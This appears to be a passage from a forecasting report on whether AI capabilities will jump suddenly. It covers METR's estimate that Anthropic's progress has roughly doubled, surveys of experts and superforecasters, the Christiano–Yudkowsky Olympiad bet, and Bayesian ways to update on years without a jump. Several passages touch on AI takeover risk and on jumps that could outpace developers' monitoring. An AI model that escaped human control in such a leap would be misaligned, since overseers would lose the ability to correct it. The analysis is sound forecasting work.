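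METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

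When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores a poorer guide to real progress.

Epoch AI's scores show how much an estimate like 1.4 depends on the dates chosen. The highest ECI score rose at about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, and at about 18 a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026, which gives a ratio of 1.4, the same as METR's. But no model in the data beat Fable 5 over the following two months, so measuring to mid-August lowers the later rate to 14 points a year and the ratio to 1.1. The measured pace is too high when the period ends with a new record and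 too low when it ends just before one. These scores alone are therefore only weak evidence that the whole industry accelerated again after 2024.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's acceleration is a delayed version of the industry's 2024 acceleration. The industry's acceleration mostly reflected OpenAI's models, because OpenAI introduced reasoning models and then held the lead. Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then to June 2026. Each company may have doubled its pace once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Nobody credited AI assistants with the first doubling, because the assistants were not yet good enough.

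This argument is strong on timing, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But METR guesses that AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

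Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and wanted to protect anything that could speed up other developers. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR's researchers can give their guess real weight, but less than if the evidence were included. For the 1.9 figure, readers can at least compare the AECI with public scores.

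Anthropic's own reports add some support. In August, the company said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2 but called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

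Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to estimate the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster human researchers would have to work to match what they achieve with AI help. If AI has doubled the pace of capabilities progress, this uplift must be far more than twofold, because progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, and AI is speeding up only the algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, and if they account for two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

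Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff report a similar uplift of about 12, but the agreement is not very strong evidence, since people often misjudge how much AI helps them and Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. A true acceleration of 1.4 would also require much less uplift.

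Growth averaged over companies can also speed up when no single company's growth does. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate changes. The same can happen to a capability index when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

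METR's result is a reason to raise the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because an acceleration at Anthropic is more likely if AI progress is beginning to speed up further AI research. It raises the probability of a discontinuity by less. Suppose a forecaster thinks such an acceleration would be 90% likely if a discontinuity were coming and 60% likely otherwise. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a credence of 10% to about 14%.

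### Whether ten years is the right threshold

The table converts these findings into progress at the rate that applied before each change.

| Advance | Measure | Lead over the earlier trend | Single model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | ECI | about 10 months | yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AECI | about 5 months | yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | hacking index | about 7 months | yes |
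| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | ECI | about 2 weeks | yes |
| Anthropic's models, October 2025 to October 2026 | AECI | about 11 months | no |
| Best models of any company, September 2024 to June 2026 | ECI | nearly 3 years | no |

The largest lead from a single model is less than a tenth of what AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Even allowing for uncertainty in the scores, o1-mini's discontinuity is only about a year at the top of its 90% interval. The two longer periods contain many models that each added a little. Treating everything since September 2024 as one advance would still give less than three years of progress at the old pace.

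Ten years of progress is a very high threshold for a sudden jump in a field that moves this fast. At 14 points a year, an AI would have to gain 140 ECI points at once, nearly four times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. On METR's measure, ten years is about 28 doublings, so a time horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 3 billion hours, or 1.5 million working years. No existing test could measure such a gain, and AI could transform the world long before it reached that level.

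A lower threshold would be more useful to people who have to prepare safeguards. One year of progress at the present rate would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 83 hours, or two working weeks. If that happened overnight, developers' tests and monitoring might no longer work.

A low threshold would count ordinary variation as jumps. With a threshold of six months, o1-mini and o1 would both qualify on the ECI, and Mythos Preview would qualify in hacking but not on the AECI. Such events would be common, and predicting one would be little help in judging whether AI might leap past human control. A forecaster also couldn't use the base rates from ships, bridges and explosives, because AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, and smaller jumps must be far more common.

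Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by giving separate probabilities for a jump of at least one year's progress and a jump of at least ten years' progress. They also need to decide in advance what earlier rate of progress they will measure jumps against. If Anthropic's pace has permanently doubled, a jump equal to two years of progress on the old trend equals only one year on the new trend, although the model and its dangers are the same.

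## Surveys, forecasts and bets

The same measurements can support very different forecasts, so some researchers ask many people for their judgement and compare the answers. They have asked about intelligence explosions, accelerations and the arrival of superintelligence, but not about a single advance equal to ten years of past progress. The answers are therefore only indirect evidence of how likely a discontinuity is.

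### AI researchers on an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts put similar questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 300 of them judged an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was a 41% to 60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022.

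People can agree that a feedback loop could cause an explosion without expecting it to, so that result is not a 50% forecast of one. When AI Impacts asked what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answers for the near term were much lower.

| After high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
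|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2047. If the chance of rapid progress after they arrive doesn't depend on when they arrive, there is about a 5% chance that they arrive by 2047 and AI becomes vastly better than humans within two years of their arrival. Even that need not involve a sudden jump, since two years leave time for many smaller advances.

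The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In 2016, 29% thought the explosion argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives these answers in full.

An older survey, from 2012 and 2013, also produced a median estimate of a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives separate medians of 15% for people from an AGI conference and 5% for the most-cited AI authors.

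A median that stays at 10% for a decade may mean that researchers saw no relevant evidence, or that they answered from a general impression they rarely revisit. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, but their answers about what would follow it hardly changed. The latest survey was in autumn 2023, before the first reasoning models, so we don't know how the same people would answer now.

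Wording can also change the answers greatly. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but they gave the same chance for all occupations only by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace and colleagues add that experts in AI are not necessarily good at forecasting.

### Where experts and superforecasters disagree

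Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared 10 of them with 8 people experienced in machine learning or AI forecasting. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

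Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The experts gave a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, to an acceleration that would put AI four years ahead of its old trend after two years. Such an acceleration would probably come through many advances.

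METR also asked participants how their forecasts would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, perhaps because they already expected such results. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on a set of day-long research tasks, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

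A single observation could remove most of the disagreement about whether progress will speed up, but the two groups would still disagree about what an acceleration would do to the world. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in one year, a median probability of more than 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, partly because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. There were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different.

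The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier. They gave these answers before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

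The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. A panelist could answer 23% because they are sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, or because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

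### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

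In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected it to take 22 years before AI could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

One bad input can make a detailed model fail. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a review of Cotra's and Tom Davidson's earlier forecasts. According to the review, both were close on spending and the price of computing power, but they assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the actual rate gives a 243-fold gain.

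Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

Famous predictions have tended to overestimate AI progress, whereas the expert surveys have tended to underestimate it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most publicized predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and only one of those had come true. The other four had predicted too much progress, for instance that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But a site that collects highly publicized predictions will find many exaggerated ones.

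The experts' underestimates don't show that AI capabilities tend to jump. If a forecast assumes that algorithms improve by 30% a year and they actually improve by 200% every year, progress will far exceed the forecast without any single large advance.

### The Olympiad bet

The prediction that came true was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for secondary-school students, between 2022 and 2025. During their debate on takeoff in November 2021, Christiano put the chance of this at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at less than 4%.

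Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility on whether an AI would win gold. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so Christiano proposed that anyone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if an AI won. If none did, Christiano would deserve only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

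In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold level, with Google's Gemini Deep Think scoring 35 of the 42 points. It is less clear whether this met the bet's exact terms, which required the AI to exist before the contest and to follow the time limits and other rules of an earlier challenge for mathematical AI. One reader thought OpenAI's result did not yet meet the standard but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it was enough that the capability existed by the end of 2025.

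Christiano had said in advance that gold might raise his credence in a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Doubling the odds from 30% gives 46%. Other accounts put his initial credence at one third, and doubling those odds gives 50%. Both calculations assume that gold is twice as likely if takeoff will be fast as it is if takeoff will be slow. The two men's percentages support that ratio only if they came from their views on takeoff.

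Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seem mostly not to have come from their views on takeoff. Christiano started with a lower figure and raised it considerably after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He realised that some problems suit a computer well, that an AI could sometimes win gold by solving only four problems, and that it would have four attempts. These reasons concern the contest and have little to do with takeoff. He also said that neither of them had particularly careful views on the question and that it would be reasonable not to update very much. One commenter, who expected most deep learning researchers to give a probability above 16%, would also have taken Yudkowsky's side, but for different reasons.

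AI's route to gold also fits Christiano's picture of continuous progress. A Google DeepMind system reached silver level in 2024, although it took longer than the contest allows. A prediction market then put the chance of gold by 2025 at 69%. A year later, systems from two competing companies reached gold in the same month. Neither solved the hardest problem, and Christiano had said he would update less if the hardest problem went unsolved.

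Suppose, for illustration, that the true chance of gold was 12% if the world was heading for a fast takeoff and 10% if it was heading for a slow one. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.2, and a gold result would raise a credence of one third in a fast takeoff to 37.5%, well short of one half.

A bet on economic growth would have tested the two views more directly. Christiano offered one based on a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky would have won only once the end of the world seemed too close for those four years to happen, so he would have had little time to benefit from winning. The two also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

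### A surprise in November 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes regular forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens in 2027. By early 2026 its members expected it to take longer. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them.

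Less than three months later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

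The forecasters responded partly by filtering their model's runs. The model contains many uncertain quantities, such as how quickly AI's judgement about research improves. Each run uses one value for every quantity and produces one possible future, and thousands of runs give a probability for each date. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, then looked at what happened next in those runs. If 4% of 10,000 runs match, the new forecast is based on 400 runs.

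The forecasters focused on the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In the filtered runs, which had to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date for this milestone was February 2027. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the typical rise in runs that had to match only the November figure.

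Filtering is a correct way to update if the model is right, but an observation to which the model assigned a very low probability is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster had 80% confidence in the model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and 20% in an alternative that gave it a 50% chance. Once the speed-up is observed, the forecaster's confidence in the model falls to 24%. The filtered runs describe what follows only if the model is right, so the forecaster needs another source for the remaining 76%.

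Under that other account, the acceleration might soon level off if AI speeds up coding more than the model assumed but is no better at choosing what to investigate. But if AI's research judgement is better than the model assumed, full automation may be very close. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the failure but could not reach strong conclusions.

The size of the surprise is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.24, a possibility that filtering only on 1.7 excludes.

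The forecasters used the filtered model and also extended several simpler trends, including Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity and the share of research tasks that the company had automated. These trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the trends all depend heavily on the same recent information from one company.

Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

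### Whether forecasters moved too far

METR's result alarmed people partly because Cotra estimates that it implies a labour uplift of about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which differs from giving each of them a team of ten because teams waste effort on coordination. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

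In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano gave a similar forecast of about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. The one-third figure is about when superintelligence arrives, unlike the older one-third credence in a fast takeoff.

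In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of these updates but fears that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks people should have made many of the updates months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will make AI more competent than any human expert.

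| Forecaster, November 2026 | Event | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | about 33% |
| AI Futures Project | superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a slowdown | more than 50% |
| Mowshowitz | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo | intelligence explosion before 2029 | more than 50% |
| Erdil | intelligence explosion before 2029 | about 20% |

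Someone could accept the highest of these figures and still think a single advance is very unlikely to produce a ten-year jump, because AI could reach the same capabilities through a rapid series of smaller improvements.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He is more cautious about the second conclusion because a large speed-up today does not show that each further improvement will produce an even larger one.

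Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but later decided that people were updating too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of data from other fields will hold back superintelligence.

He also suspects that Anthropic has increased its computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive. Cotra's calculation gives labour and experiment computing equal weight, so twice the usual experiment computing would halve the labour needed for a given speed-up. In a more detailed model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment computing makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI.

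Tadepalli's other main doubt is about the productivity estimates. Anthropic's figure of about 12 comes from informal polls in which staff responded with emoji. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

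The OpenAI figure is far below 12, though it probably understates the total gain because it compares the newest models with an older AI rather than with unaided work. If the 1.24-fold gain from experiments and a 1.11-fold gain from AI multiply, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. That is below METR's main estimate of 1.9 but within the range it considers plausible.

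## Revising a credence while no transition has occurred

A forecaster who in 2020 gave some probability to a discontinuity has now seen six years pass without one. Those years are evidence, and how much they should count depends on how often the forecaster expected a discontinuity.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Dividing the number of past discontinuities by the number of years gives zero, which implies that a first one could never happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the reverse case, asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the event has the same unknown probability on every trial, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any trials. After *n* trials without the event, its probability on the next trial is then 1/(*n* + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over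 AI timelines”* (2022) explains this as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

AI research is usually said to have begun at Dartmouth College in 1956. Hardly anyone measured general capability before the 2020s, but if we assume it has had no discontinuities in the seventy years since 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of one next year. After *n* years without a discontinuity, the chance of none in the next *m* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 12%.

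The 12% estimate is too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance on the first trial. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that, under this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth would have had to expect AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. Seventy years of failure lower the estimate a great deal, but the starting figure was absurd. The rule also gives the same 12% to a jump of ten years' progress and a jump of a thousand years' progress, since neither has happened.

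Early on, the estimate also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials the 91% becomes 83%, and with one-month trials it becomes 99%. The difference shrinks as the record grows. After seventy years without a transition, both lengths give about 12% for the next decade.

### Starting from a lower probability

Davidson lets the forecaster choose the probability of success on the first trial, *f*. After *n* failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 1/*f*), which is Laplace's rule when *f* is 1/2. The table applies this formula to discontinuities, counting each year since 1956 as one trial.

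| First-trial probability | Next year, after 70 quiet years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.093% | 0.9% |

Years without a transition lower the estimate much only when there are many of them compared with 1/*f*. In the bottom row, seventy such years lower the yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.093%. Davidson similarly concluded that anyone who in 2021 gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have started with a low expectation, because the failures to develop it since 1956 could not have lowered a high one that far.

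The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of *f*. For AGI, Davidson's reference classes included 11 major advances that scientific fields had pursued, which took a median of 75 years, and notable mathematical conjectures, which each had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. He favoured 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, but called all his arguments for these figures fairly weak. For discontinuities, AI Impacts' average rate for past technologies suggests 1/1,000, while Sempere's adjusted figures for AI suggest about 1/170.

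The full formula has another input, *v*, which measures how sure the forecaster was of *f* at the start. After *n* failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*). If *f* is 1/100, fifty failures lower the probability to 1/600 when *v* is 0.1, to 1/150 when *v* is 1, and to 1/105 when *v* is 10. Davidson thought the first drop too large and the last too small, and mostly set *v* to 1.

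A forecaster can set *f*, the probability of success on the first trial, by working backwards from the chance of a transition over a longer period. This helps because it is hard to say what AI's first attempt was, and a commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and cannot have a sensible probability. A 10% chance of a transition in the first twenty years implies an *f* of 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2,161 for monthly ones. After seventy years without a transition, both give a 3.8% chance of one in the next decade.

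### Years, computing power and research effort

If progress depends on resources, a calendar year is a poor unit for counting trials. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% rise in the total research done so far, or as a 1% rise in the computing power of the largest training run. About seventy such rises make a doubling. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with years, 8% with research and 15% with computing power. The research estimate was higher than the one based on years because he assumed that AI research was growing by 11% a year, against 4.3% for research in general, so each year contained more trials. With computing power, he also gave weight to a later starting date, which leaves fewer failures to count.

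The choice between counting years and counting doublings also matters for discontinuities. Davidson's figures imply that the largest training run doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. If we assume for simplicity that it has doubled twice a year since then, the total is now 71, almost the same as the number of years, so a forecaster who starts with an *f* of 1/500 would revise it by about the same amount on either count. But the next decade would add ten years or twenty doublings, so the chance of a discontinuity in that decade is 1.7% if the forecaster counts years and 3.4% if they count doublings.

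If research effort is the unit, a year without a discontinuity is more informative when research accelerates. At Davidson's rate, the stock of past research grows 11% in an ordinary year. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive, the stock would grow 110% in a year, as much proportional growth as in seven ordinary years. A year without a discontinuity would then count as seven. The chance of a discontinuity in the following year would also be about seven times as high, even if individual advances were no larger than before.

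### Six quiet years

All of these formulas assume that the event will happen if the trials go on long enough. A forecaster may instead suspect that AI is not prone to large jumps. Sempere allowed for this in 2020 by giving a 30% credence that AI is prone to them and, if it is, a 2% chance of one per year.

The probability of six years in a row without a jump is 0.98^6, or 88.6%, if AI is prone to jumps at a rate of 2% a year, and 100% if it is not prone to them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.886, which lowers the credence that AI is prone to jumps from 30% to 27.5%. The probability of a jump in the next year falls from 0.6% to 0.55%. It would take 44 years without a jump to halve the original credence to 15%.

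The same six years without a jump are much stronger evidence against a hypothesis that predicts frequent jumps than against one that predicts rare jumps. If the chance of a jump is 20% a year, the chance of six years without one is only 26%, so a 30% credence in that hypothesis should fall to 10%.

### Jumps that wait for a threshold

Quiet years may also provide no evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a software intelligence explosion that starts when AI takes over improving AI. A forecaster might think that discontinuities, too, become possible only once AI does most AI research. On that view, a quiet year before that point is certain whether the hypothesis is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

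AI had probably not reached that threshold by August 2026. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task. In March, its model Claude did most of the task from a general request, with a person approving the result, for 1% of this work. By August the share was 26%. None of the work was fully automated. Someone who suspects that a company has secretly gone further can still learn a little from the absence of a jump. If they think there is a 25% chance that the threshold was passed a year ago, and a 20% chance of a jump each year after it is passed, the likelihood ratio for the past year is 0.95.

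In the comments on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, one reader compares the wait for a takeoff to the years before Covid. Knowing how many years passed without Covid after 2010 would not have helped anyone predict how fast it would spread. The reader suspects that an intelligence explosion depends on some mental ability that people cannot scale up and AI eventually can. If so, an AI that fails to set one off shows only that its own abilities were insufficient. The post's author replies that the first automated researchers may work much like a large human workforce, so the returns to human research are evidence about at least the start of a takeoff. This reply is stronger if AI takes over research gradually, because researchers can then measure the returns along the way.

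A forecaster can give weight to both hypotheses. For example, they could assign 15% to a steady 2% chance of a jump each year, 15% to a 20% chance each year that starts only at the threshold, and 70% to no jumps.

| Point in time | Steady | Threshold | No jumps | Chance of a jump in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0.3% |
| After 6 quiet years, before the threshold | 13.5% | 15.3% | 71.2% | 0.3% |
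| AI has just reached the threshold | 13.5% | 15.3% | 71.2% | 3.3% |
| After 5 more quiet years | 13.8% | 5.7% | 80.5% | 1.4% |

The hazard rate rises about twelvefold when AI reaches the threshold, even though no jump has happened and the forecaster's opinion of the three hypotheses hasn't changed. Years without a jump count against the threshold hypothesis only after that point. Davidson found a similar pattern when he modelled AGI as a series of separate steps. The yearly chance of AGI was very low at first, rose to a peak and then slowly declined.

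### Precursors named in advance

Because large jumps are rare under every hypothesis here, a forecaster can learn faster from smaller events. If AI is prone to jumps, jumps of one year's progress should be more common than jumps of ten years' progress. For example, a single model might gain at least a year's progress on its predecessors in 30% of years if AI is prone to jumps, and in 5% of years if it isn't. Seeing such a model would then raise a forecaster's credence that AI is prone to jumps from 30% to 72%. A year without one would lower it from 30% to 24%, as much as fifteen years without an event that has a 2% chance per year.

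The forecaster has to choose the measure and the size of the jump before seeing the scores. On Globaia's chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. At 14 points a year, that 11.5-point gain would take about ten months. It took five, so the newer model was about five months ahead of that rate. That is well short of a year, but someone who chose the threshold after seeing the score could set it at four months and announce a jump. Epoch AI also recalculates the index as it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

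*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* lists observations that would make an acceleration driven by AI research more likely, and grades their strength in advance. Continued acceleration after the supply of chips neared its limits would be strong evidence, as would continued major discoveries about algorithms by groups with few chips. Large gains from automated coding would be weaker evidence, because the post's author expects the main constraint after full automation to be judgement about what to research.

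Another test will be possible at the end of 2027. Globaia explains that if Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time change, 2027 should bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years' worth. A result near either figure would help to show whether gains are compounding, but not whether any of the progress came in a single leap.

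Other signs show how near the threshold is. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete triggers for revising plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would raise the hazard rate for someone who already gives weight to the threshold hypothesis. Either sign would be evidence for the hypothesis itself only if the hypothesis had made that sign more likely.

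### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster's present credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold after an observation, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This rule is called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. In the example of one-year jumps, the forecaster's credence is 30%. Seeing a jump, which has a 12.5% probability, would raise it to 72%, and not seeing one would lower it to 24%. The weighted average is 0.125 × 72% + 0.875 × 24% = 30%. Because the more likely outcome lowers the credence slightly, someone who thinks jumps are possible should expect their credence to drift down in most years.

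The rule excludes the argument, easy to make in 2026, that faster progress confirms a coming jump because the feedback loop has started, and that slow progress would also have confirmed it because pressure was building up unseen. If every possible outcome would raise the credence, it should have been higher already. Anyone who raised their credence because of the 2024 acceleration, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts at 90%, should be able to say how much a steady pace would have lowered it.

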